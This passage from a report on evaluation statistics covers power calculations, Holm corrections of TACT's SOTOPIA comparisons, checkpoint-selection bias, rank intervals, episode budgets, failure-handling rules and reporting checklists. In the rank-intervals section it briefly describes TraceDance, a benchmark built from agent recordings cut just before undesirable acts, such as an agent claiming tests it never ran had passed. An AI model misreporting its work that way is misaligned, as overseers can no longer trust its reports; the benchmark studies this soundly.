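n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [V(difference) + V(run A) / K(A) + V(run B) / K(B)] / (smallest difference)²

V(difference) is the variance across questions of the true difference between the systems, V(run) is each system's variance between runs, and K is the number of runs per question. When episodes are grouped by scenario, researchers can count scenarios instead of questions and use the variances of scenario averages.

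Pairing removes the noise from question difficulty that the systems share but leaves the run noise of both, so run noise makes up a larger part of the remaining noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that run noise is typically larger than question-sampling noise in paired comparisons of two models. Repeated runs can therefore be more useful for comparing systems than for measuring one system's score.

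In a worked example, Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions, assuming no run noise and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores. By Miller's own formula, that correlation halves the variance of the difference, but Miller reduces it by only a third in the example. With the corrected variance, about 727 questions are enough.

### Eight comparisons at once

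If there are no real differences, eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, chance of producing at least one false alarm. TACT's eight comparisons all use TACT's scores, so they are not independent and the figure is somewhat different, but it is still above 5%.

The *Holm procedure* keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 / 8, the second with 0.05 / 7, and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its threshold, that comparison and all later ones count as not significant.

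Gong and colleagues state that they made no such correction. The table shows the procedure applied to their results on the full benchmark, with approximate p-values calculated from the published intervals. Two of the rivals are reduced versions of TACT. During training, TACT uses one specialist model that shortens a reply's wording (expression) and another that can change what the reply proposes (strategy). Each reduced version has only one of them.

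| TACT compared with | Lead in goal completion | 95% interval | Approximate p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | +1.28 | 0.95 to 1.63 | < 0.0001 | 0.0063 | Yes |
| Untrained model told to be concise | +0.92 | 0.62 to 1.23 | < 0.0001 | 0.0071 | Yes |
| Training on a larger model's replies | +0.77 | 0.46 to 1.11 | < 0.0001 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| Sotopia-RL | +0.82 | 0.47 to 1.17 | < 0.0001 | 0.0100 | Yes |
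| Vanilla OPD (feedback from a larger model on every token) | +0.65 | 0.33 to 0.98 | < 0.0001 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Strategy specialist only | +0.54 | 0.25 to 0.83 | 0.0003 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| SFT+SDPO | +0.34 | 0.03 to 0.65 | 0.034 | 0.0250 | No |
| Expression specialist only | +0.28 | 0.00 to 0.56 | 0.047 | 0.0500 | No |

All eight intervals exclude zero (the last starts at 0.002), but two of the leads are no longer significant after the correction. The last p-value is below its own threshold, but the procedure stops at the row before it.

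The two failures concern important claims. SFT+SDPO is the strongest rival from earlier work in the table, and the comparison with the expression-only version tests whether adding the strategy specialist raises goal completion. If Gong and colleagues had named SFT+SDPO in advance as their only comparison, a p-value of 0.034 would have been enough without correction, but a reader who singles it out after seeing the scores needs the correction.

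On SOTOPIA-Hard, only the leads over SFT+SDPO and Sotopia-RL have intervals that exclude zero. The lead over Sotopia-RL is the clearer of the two, but its p-value of about 0.0065, from the t-distribution, is slightly above the first Holm threshold of 0.00625. By this rough calculation, none of the eight leads on the hard set is significant after the Holm correction.

### Picking the best checkpoint

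Holm's procedure corrects for the comparisons that researchers list, but not for versions of a system that they tried and did not report. When researchers pick the best of many prompts or checkpoints, part of its score is usually due to luck.

Suppose 29 checkpoints are equally good and chance moves each one's score with a standard deviation of 0.15 (an invented figure). The highest score will exceed the true value by about 0.30 on average. With 96 checkpoints, the average excess is about 0.37. Either excess could explain a lead of 0.28 over a rival scored only once.

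Gong and colleagues tested TACT's 96 development checkpoints, 29 of them trained at the final model's learning rate, on 90 tasks from the same benchmark. The TACT checkpoint in their main table comes from partway through training, but for several other methods they tested only the final checkpoint. They state that their intervals don't adjust for selection. The actual bias is probably smaller than in the example, because the scores of neighbouring checkpoints rise and fall together. The published scores also come from a separate evaluation with 450 episodes, so luck in single conversations wouldn't carry over, although an unusually good fit with these scenarios would.

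The usual remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of scenarios and test it on a separate set. AgentSense comes close to this because Gong and colleagues had chosen their checkpoints before running it. On AgentSense, TACT scored 5.8 percentage points above the untrained model (0.8 to 10.8) but 0.4 points below vanilla OPD (−4.8 to 4.2), which it had clearly beaten on SOTOPIA. Checkpoint selection may have contributed to that change, but so may the differences in scenarios, judge and scoring.

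Another check is a *null test*, which compares a system with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes one because a sound procedure should rarely find a difference between two samples from the same model. Gong and colleagues' data allow a similar comparison, because they ran the untrained model twice with a copy of itself as the partner. It averaged 4.33 in the run used as the main table's baseline and 4.58 in the run used for the self-play results. This gap of 0.25 is nearly as large as TACT's lead over the expression-only version, although some of the gap may come from differences in how failed conversations were recovered.

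### Rank intervals

Leaderboards commonly sort models by a single average without showing which leads the data support, as *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) notes. A *rank interval* combines the pairwise tests into a range of positions for each model. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, construct it as follows:

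1. Test every pair of models in both directions, using paired differences.
2. For each model, apply the Holm procedure to its comparisons, with half of the allowed error for each direction.
3. The model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models that are significantly better.
4. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

In a ranking of nine models, if one is significantly better than model A and four are significantly worse, A's rank interval is 2 to 5. This interval is valid for a single model chosen in advance. Claims about the whole leaderboard need intervals that are all correct at once, which requires a multiple-comparisons correction across all pairs of models. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes the same distinction between a rank set for one model and rank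 sets for all models.

*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports rank intervals for nine models, though it isn't a social benchmark. It uses recordings of AI agents at work, mostly on coding and office tasks. Each recording is cut just before the agent did something undesirable, such as claiming that tests it never ran had passed. Other models then write the next turn, and three judge models score it. Min and colleagues built 107 small benchmarks this way, one for each type of behaviour and setting requested. To get the rank intervals, they resampled the 107 benchmarks 5,000 times and ranked the models in each sample.

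| Model | Pass rate (95% interval) | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.5% (28.7 to 38.2) | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.3% (24.8 to 34.0) | 2 to 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.6% (24.2 to 33.2) | 2 to 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.5% (24.3 to 32.8) | 2 to 5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.2% (23.4 to 31.1) | 2 to 5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 23.5% (19.5 to 27.7) | 6 to 9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 23.3% (19.3 to 27.7) | 6 to 9 |
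| Kimi-K3 | 23.3% (19.2 to 27.8) | 6 to 9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 22.9% (19.1 to 26.9) | 6 to 9 |

Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of the samples. Its pass-rate interval overlaps those of the next four models, but its paired lead over second place is 4.2 percentage points (1.7 to 6.6). The fifth model leads the sixth by 3.7 points (0.9 to 6.4). Differences between neighbouring models are not significant within second to fifth place or within sixth to ninth, so the nine leaderboard positions represent three levels of performance.

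The intervals for the middle ranks may still be too narrow. Resampling starts from the observed scores, so it treats a small accidental lead as if it were real. In simulations with tied models, Neuhof and Benjamini found that bootstrap rank intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals from the Holm procedure. If the four models behind Claude Opus 4.8 are equally good, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's interval should run from 2 to 5, like the other three. First place is less vulnerable because Claude Opus 4.8 isn't nearly tied with the next model.

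Rank intervals also depend on the unit of analysis. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 combinations as independent, every model had a distinct rank, but that analysis doesn't support claims about new subjects. When they treated the 57 subjects as the units, which does support such claims, several intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth.

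### Differences large enough to matter

With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore suggest testing whether a lead exceeds an *indifference margin*, a difference too small to matter in practice, such as 2 percentage points on MMLU. If users of SOTOPIA wouldn't care about a difference of less than half a point in goal completion, only two of TACT's eight leads on the full benchmark, those over the untrained model and its concise version, would have intervals entirely above the margin.

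A margin can also support a claim that two systems are about equally good, if the whole interval for their difference lies within it. A non-significant result alone can't support that claim. The interval for TACT's difference from vanilla OPD on AgentSense is −4.8 to 4.2 percentage points, which would pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with one of 3. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes such bounds in advance, since otherwise researchers could choose whichever margin gives the answer they want.

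The value of a lead on one measure also depends on the system's other results. On the full benchmark, TACT scored 0.34 higher than SFT+SDPO on goal completion and used about a third fewer tokens. But it scored 0.67 lower on relationships, and its average over all seven dimensions was slightly lower (2.71 against 2.79). A developer might therefore prefer TACT for a negotiation assistant but not for a companion.

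### What a small p-value leaves out

Because TACT's intervals treat the partner, judge and wording as fixed, even a tiny p-value supports only a claim about new scenarios under the same conditions. Gong and colleagues also tested four of the methods with other partners. These are the goal scores on the full benchmark:

| Method | Partner: untrained Qwen3.5-4B | Partner: Llama-3.1-8B | Self-play |
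|---|---|---|---|
| TACT | 5.61 | 5.81 | 6.03 |
| Vanilla OPD | 4.96 | 5.55 | 5.25 |
| Untrained model told to be concise | 4.69 | 4.68 | 4.77 |
| Untrained model | 4.33 | 4.99 | 4.58 |

TACT ranks first in every column, but its lead over vanilla OPD is 0.65 with the Qwen partner and 0.26 with Llama. The published interval for the Qwen lead is 0.33 to 0.98, which excludes the Llama lead. Both leads can be correct, because the interval doesn't account for a change of partner.

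The two versions of the untrained model even change order depending on the partner. The instruction to be concise raised the model's score by 0.36 with Qwen as the partner and lowered it by 0.30 with Llama. Gong and colleagues don't give an interval for this comparison. If its standard error is about 0.16, like those of TACT's leads, the gain with Qwen would have a p-value of about 0.02. A researcher who tested only with Qwen could then have reported a significant improvement, even though the score fell with Llama.

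Changing the judge had a smaller effect. TACT's lead over vanilla OPD on the same conversations was 0.65 with DeepSeek-v4-pro, 0.56 with Kimi K2.6 and 0.48 with GLM-5.2. There is no comparable test with reworded prompts.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard errors in TACT's table were half the size needed for a claim about new partners, judges and wordings, TACT's lead over the strategy-only version would fall from 3.6 standard errors to 1.8. That would not be significant, even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

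## Designing and reporting an evaluation that others can repeat

Most benchmark papers give readers no way to judge whether a lead could be due to chance. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Recent papers on SOTOPIA often do repeat their tests or give error bars, but the repeats and error bars don't all measure the same thing.

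### What current error bars cover

In *SOTOPIA-Ω*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on conversations that follow negotiation strategies. They write that they "sample the evaluation results three times" for every task and report the average. This sentence comes just after the judge's settings, which suggests that the judge scored each conversation three times, but they don't say whether the models also played the conversations again. If the models didn't, readers can learn little from the average about how much the results vary by chance, because the judge ran at temperature 0 and would usually have given the same scores each time.

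*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* is also unclear about its number of runs. Its models played each task once in self-play and twice with GPT-4o, with each side speaking first once. The paper describes its results as averages of four runs but doesn't explain how it got four runs from two episodes with GPT-4o. The two episodes also aren't identical runs, because the speaking order could cause a difference between them.

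The error bars in the SocialRL and TACT papers are easier to interpret. For SOTOPIA-Hard, Wang and colleagues give the standard deviation across five repeats of the same 14 scenarios, which is 0.30 points for SocialRL with Qwen2.5-7B as the partner. Gong and colleagues give intervals over scenarios, and TACT's is 2.8 points wide. SocialRL's error bar doesn't account for a change of scenarios, so its much smaller size doesn't show that the score is more precise.

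| Question | Error bar that answers it | Reported for |
|---|---|---|
| Would the judge score the same transcripts the same way? | Spread between repeated judgements | Possibly averaged in SOTOPIA-Ω, but without a spread |
| Would the model do as well if it played these scenarios again? | Spread between complete reruns | SocialRL |
| Would it do as well on new scenarios of the same kind? | Interval over scenarios | TACT |
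| Would training the model again work as well? | Spread between training runs | None of the four |

### Dividing a fixed budget

Researchers planning a benchmark have to choose between writing more scenarios and playing each one more often. Suppose that a new scenario costs S to write and check, an episode costs E to run and judge, and the benchmark has k scenarios with m episodes each:

variance of the average = V(scenario) / k + V(run) / (k × m)

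budget = k × (S + m × E)

Solving the second equation for k and substituting it into the first gives:

variance × budget = S × V(scenario) + E × V(run) + m × E × V(scenario) + S × V(run) / m

The first two terms don't depend on m. The third grows with m and the fourth shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at:

m = √[(S / E) × (V(run) / V(scenario))]

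Survey researchers use the same formula to decide how many households to visit in each town. For example, if a scenario costs $18, an episode costs $0.50 and both variances are 4, the best number of episodes per scenario is √(36 × 1) = 6. With a budget of $2,100, the options compare like this:

| Episodes per scenario | Scenarios | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 113 | 0.266 |
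| 3 | 107 | 321 | 0.223 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 0.216 |
| 12 | 87 | 1,044 | 0.223 |
| 30 | 63 | 1,890 | 0.256 |

Running 3 to 12 episodes per scenario is nearly as good as running 6, so rough estimates of the variances are enough. A pilot with three episodes of each of 20 scenarios can provide them. V(run) is the average variance within a scenario, and V(scenario) is the variance of the scenario averages minus V(run) / 3. With the same costs, six to nine episodes per scenario would be best given the variances Bogavelli and colleagues found for task completion in EVA-Bench, which is close to the five they used.

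If the scenarios already exist, S is close to zero and the formula gives a number below 1, so it makes sense to play every available scenario once before repeating any.

Comparing models changes both the costs and the variances in this calculation. Each scenario is written once for all models, but each extra episode must be run with every model, so with ten models, one more episode per scenario costs 10 × $0.50 = $5. The variances are now those of the difference between two models' scores. With paired scenarios, V(scenario) might fall from 4 to 1 while V(run) rises from 4 to 8. The best number of episodes per scenario is then √(18 / 5 × 8 / 1) = 5.4, so the two changes nearly cancel out in this example.

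### Adding partners, judges and wordings

Six episodes per scenario can cover every combination of three partners and two prompt wordings instead of being identical runs. The judge can alternate from one scenario to the next. The schedule should be the same for every model.

The next table shows the effect on the standard error of the difference between two models. It uses the invented variances from the earlier generalizability coefficient example, which are 0.10 for the model-by-partner interaction, 0.05 for model-by-judge and 0.05 for model-by-wording. Each variance is counted twice because a difference involves two models.

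| | One of each | Varied | Varied, half the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, with 6 episodes each | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Partners, judges, wordings | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Error from scenarios and run noise | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| Error from partners | 0.200 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Error from judges | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Error from wordings | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
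| Cost for ten models | $4,800 | $4,800 | $2,400 |

The last design needs half the resources of the first and is more precise. A team that used the first design and accounted only for scenarios and run noise would report a standard error of √0.023 = 0.15 instead of 0.65. The smaller figure is correct only for a claim limited to the partner, judge and wording that the team used.

The table assumes that all partners and judges cost the same per episode. In practice, adding a partner also takes work, such as checking that it follows the instructions. If each extra partner, judge or wording has a fixed cost c, the best number of each is proportional to √(V / c), where V is the variance of its interaction with the model. Even the varied design has 80% power only for differences of about 1.2 points or more, so a team that wants to detect smaller differences would need to add partners before scenarios.

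### When an episode fails

Benchmarks differ in how they handle output they can't use, such as a move in the wrong format. HICO-Bench counts a failed generation as a failure of the task. SocialGym applies the rules of the game to malformed moves, which made up between 0.6% and 11.1% of calls. If a game takes ten calls per player and errors are independent, a player makes at least one malformed move in 6% of games at the lower rate and 69% at the higher one.

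Gong and colleagues recovered every failed case instead of scoring it as zero. For the untrained model and its concise version, they restarted failed conversations with a new random seed and kept the first that worked. For several other methods, they continued from the last valid turn. Another model, Kimi K2.6, repaired the format without changing the content. If it couldn't, the character did nothing for that turn. Restarting and continuing aren't equivalent, because a restarted conversation may avoid the situation that caused the failure.

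The number of recovered conversations differed greatly between methods, so how they are scored matters. The table shows goal completion on the full benchmark and what it would be if every recovered conversation had counted as 0. The recalculation is based on the assumption that these conversations scored as well as the method's average. Prompted OPD is vanilla OPD with an extra instruction to the larger model that gives the feedback.

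| Method | Conversations recovered (of 450) | Published score | Score with failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACT | 0 | 5.61 | 5.61 |
| SFT+SDPO | 52 | 5.28 | 4.67 |
| Prompted OPD | 0 | 5.15 | 5.15 |
| Vanilla OPD | 13 | 4.96 | 4.82 |
| Training on a larger model's replies | 10 | 4.84 | 4.73 |
| Untrained model told to be concise | 16 | 4.69 | 4.52 |
| Untrained model | 22 | 4.33 | 4.12 |

SFT+SDPO falls from second place to fifth, and TACT's lead over it grows from 0.34 to about 0.9. The real change would be smaller if the recovered conversations had gone badly anyway. Sotopia-RL needed 31 recoveries, but Gong and colleagues don't say how many were conversations and how many were only missing ratings.

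The right rule depends on the claim. A company that wants to deploy an agent should count unusable output as a failure, because its customers would experience it as one. A researcher who wants to know how well a model negotiates might prefer to repair the format. In either case, it makes sense to rerun episodes that failed because of an outage at the hosting company, since the model didn't cause the failure.

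Dropping failed episodes is usually worse than either rule. Suppose a model would average 5 over 90 scenarios, including an average of only 2 on the ten hardest. If it fails on exactly those ten and the researchers drop them, its average rises to 5.4. That increase is larger than the improvement of TACT training over SFT+SDPO.

The move that a program substitutes for an unreadable reply can also distort the result. In Ye and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, if the program still couldn't read a reply after one retry, it recorded a defection. A model that formats its answers badly would therefore look less cooperative, and its partner might retaliate. Readers need to know how often the program recorded these default defections with each prompt format before they can attribute a drop in cooperation to the model's choices.

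Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing the rule before they see the scores, applying it to every model and publishing the number of failures for each. If another reasonable rule changes the ranking, they should show both rankings.

### What to publish

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Exact model versions and test dates | A company can replace the model behind a name |
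| Sampling settings | Temperature can change the order of models |
| Full prompts | A different format can change a model's behaviour |
| Partner or simulated user | Some models do much better with one partner than another |
| Roles and speaking order | One role may be easier, and opening a negotiation can be a disadvantage |
| Judge, its prompt and the rubric | Scores from different judges or scales aren't comparable |
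| List of scenarios | Papers have used "SOTOPIA-Hard" for different sets |
| Failures and exclusions | The rule for failed episodes can change the ranking |
| Transcripts | Others can score them again and look for errors |
| Score of every episode | Others can run paired tests and group the episodes by scenario |
| What the error bars cover | An interval for new scenarios doesn't cover new partners |

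Even careful papers leave some details unclear, such as which partner each model interacted with. Zhang and colleagues list scores for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with GPT-3.5 as the partner, but the scores on all seven dimensions are identical to those in the original SOTOPIA paper, where Zhou and colleagues averaged over four partners. Zhang and colleagues probably copied them, in which case some of the models they compare had different partners.

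Papers should also report the exact rubric the judge used. The SOTOPIA-Ω paper and the hierarchical-reasoning paper both give the financial benefits scale as 0 to 10, but the original rubric uses −5 to 5. This is probably a slip in the text, because the scores look normal. If the judge had used the new scale, the overall scores wouldn't be comparable with earlier ones, and a reader can only rule this out by seeing the judge's prompt.

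Researchers should also record what the software did, because it can differ from what they requested. The hierarchical-reasoning paper lists a temperature of 0.7 for OpenAI's o1, which has no temperature setting. Gong and colleagues requested a judge called DeepSeek-v4-flash for AgentSense, but the saved responses name the model as deepseek-flash. The two names may well refer to the same model, but Gong and colleagues found the discrepancy only because they had kept the responses.

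Speaking order is easy to report. Zhang and colleagues list every task in which the partner speaks first, including 32 of the 70 hard tasks. Gong and colleagues split the roles and first turns evenly on AgentSense. On SOTOPIA, they always gave the tested model the first character's role, so those results don't show how TACT would do in the other role.

Published transcripts should be exact copies, because tidying them up could change their scores. In the hierarchical-reasoning paper, researchers made tiny edits to 50 conversations, such as adding a space or changing a punctuation mark, and had a model score eight versions of each. The variance between versions reached 0.6, a standard deviation of almost 0.8 points on a ten-point scale.

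Gong and colleagues link each conversation to its ratings with a *hash*, a short string that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. This lets them confirm that a score belongs to a particular transcript. Outsiders can do the same only once they have the files. Gong and colleagues promise to release the code after the paper is accepted.

Publishing everything lets developers train on the scenarios and transcripts. If a benchmark depends on hidden partners or scenarios, its maintainers can give the files to an outside auditor first and publish them when replacing the test set.

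### When a judge or partner disappears

Zhang and colleagues name the dated versions of their partner, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, and their judge, gpt-4-0613. Readers therefore know which models they would need, but not how to get them once OpenAI stops hosting them.

If only the judge is no longer available, stored transcripts solve most of the problem because a new judge can score them. Researchers can also use them to collect human ratings, test a new rubric or correct scores after fixing a bug in the scoring program. They need transcripts from every model in the ranking, because if they can rescore only the winner, they have no new scores to compare it with.

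Transcripts are much less useful if the partner is no longer available. They still allow comparisons between models tested with that partner, but they can't show how a new model would have done. Replaying the partner's recorded lines doesn't work, because those lines respond to what another model said. For example, the new model might offer $70 for an antique chair, while the recorded seller responds to an offer of $90.

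The best substitute is to test several old models with the new partner. This shows how the scores shift, but a single correction may not fit all models. In the SocialRL results from Wang and colleagues, switching the partner from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-5.5 changed the scores of six methods by between −2.58 and +0.24 points. A maintainer who subtracted the average shift from every old score would get the ranking wrong. The old models therefore need to play again with the new partner, which is impossible if their companies have withdrawn them too.

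Models with downloadable weights avoid much of this risk. Anyone who keeps a copy of Qwen3.5-4B, the partner in the main TACT tests, can still run it years later, although rounding may change individual conversations. Designers who prefer a stronger hosted partner can include a downloadable one in the rotation, so that at least part of the ranking remains repeatable.

### TRAILS and the Social Simulation Audit Card

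A complete record lets others repeat an evaluation, but it doesn't show whether the conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice. Ye and colleagues propose two tools for checking this in social simulations. TRAILS is a list of 13 kinds of choices that researchers can vary. Five concern how the software presents a fixed set-up to the models:

- the format of descriptions
- the order and placement of instructions
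- wording and labels
- the presentation of past events
- the sequence of interactions

The other eight change the simulation itself:

- the underlying model and its settings
- the characters' traits and goals
- how characters reason and update their beliefs
- memory
- the rules of interaction
- interventions, such as a moderator's warnings
- the environment, such as a social network's structure
- the size and make-up of the population

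The Social Simulation Audit Card applies this list to a particular claim in five steps:

1. State the claim.
2. Choose which items to vary and decide whether each is relevant to the claim.
3. Write down the planned changes in advance, along with what must stay the same.
4. Report how much the results changed.
5. State how far the claim holds.

Each claim receives one of four verdicts: robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive. For example, a claim about GPT-5.2's cooperation is implementation-sensitive because the result depends heavily on the format of the character description. A claim about echo chambers in the simulated social network is scope-limited because the results depend on whether like-minded people start out connected. That dependence is reasonable, so it does not discredit the claim.

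The second step matters a lot because the same change in results can lead to a mild or harsh verdict, depending on whether the researchers call the choice relevant. Deciding this in advance prevents them from picking the milder label afterwards, but two teams could still disagree. The verdict "robust" also requires enough data. Gemini's 13.8-point gap between history formats wasn't statistically significant, but the true effect could be that large, so "inconclusive" would be more accurate than "robust".

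TRAILS leaves out measurement, so someone who audits a benchmark has to add the judge, the rubric and the rule for failed episodes. Testing the full list is also expensive. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiments covered only three of the 13 items, yet they took 6,000 games and about 72,000 model calls, with ten versions of the prompts, five opponents, four models and 30 runs of each combination. Testing the original setup plus one alternative for each of the 13 items on SOTOPIA's 450 tasks would take 14 × 450 = 6,300 episodes per model. At SocialGym's average of about 4 cents per episode, ten models would cost roughly $2,300, but long conversations with an expensive partner and judge could cost many times more. The audit would still miss effects that appear only when two choices change together, and testing every combination of 13 two-way choices would take 8,192 versions of the benchmark.

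Ye and colleagues don't expect every study to cover the whole list. They suggest that exploratory work check prompts, random seeds and models, and that claims meant to guide policy meet a higher standard. For a benchmark, a less demanding option is for researchers to pick the two or three choices most likely to favour some models over others and vary them across the episodes already planned. They can still use TRAILS as a checklist of what they left untested.
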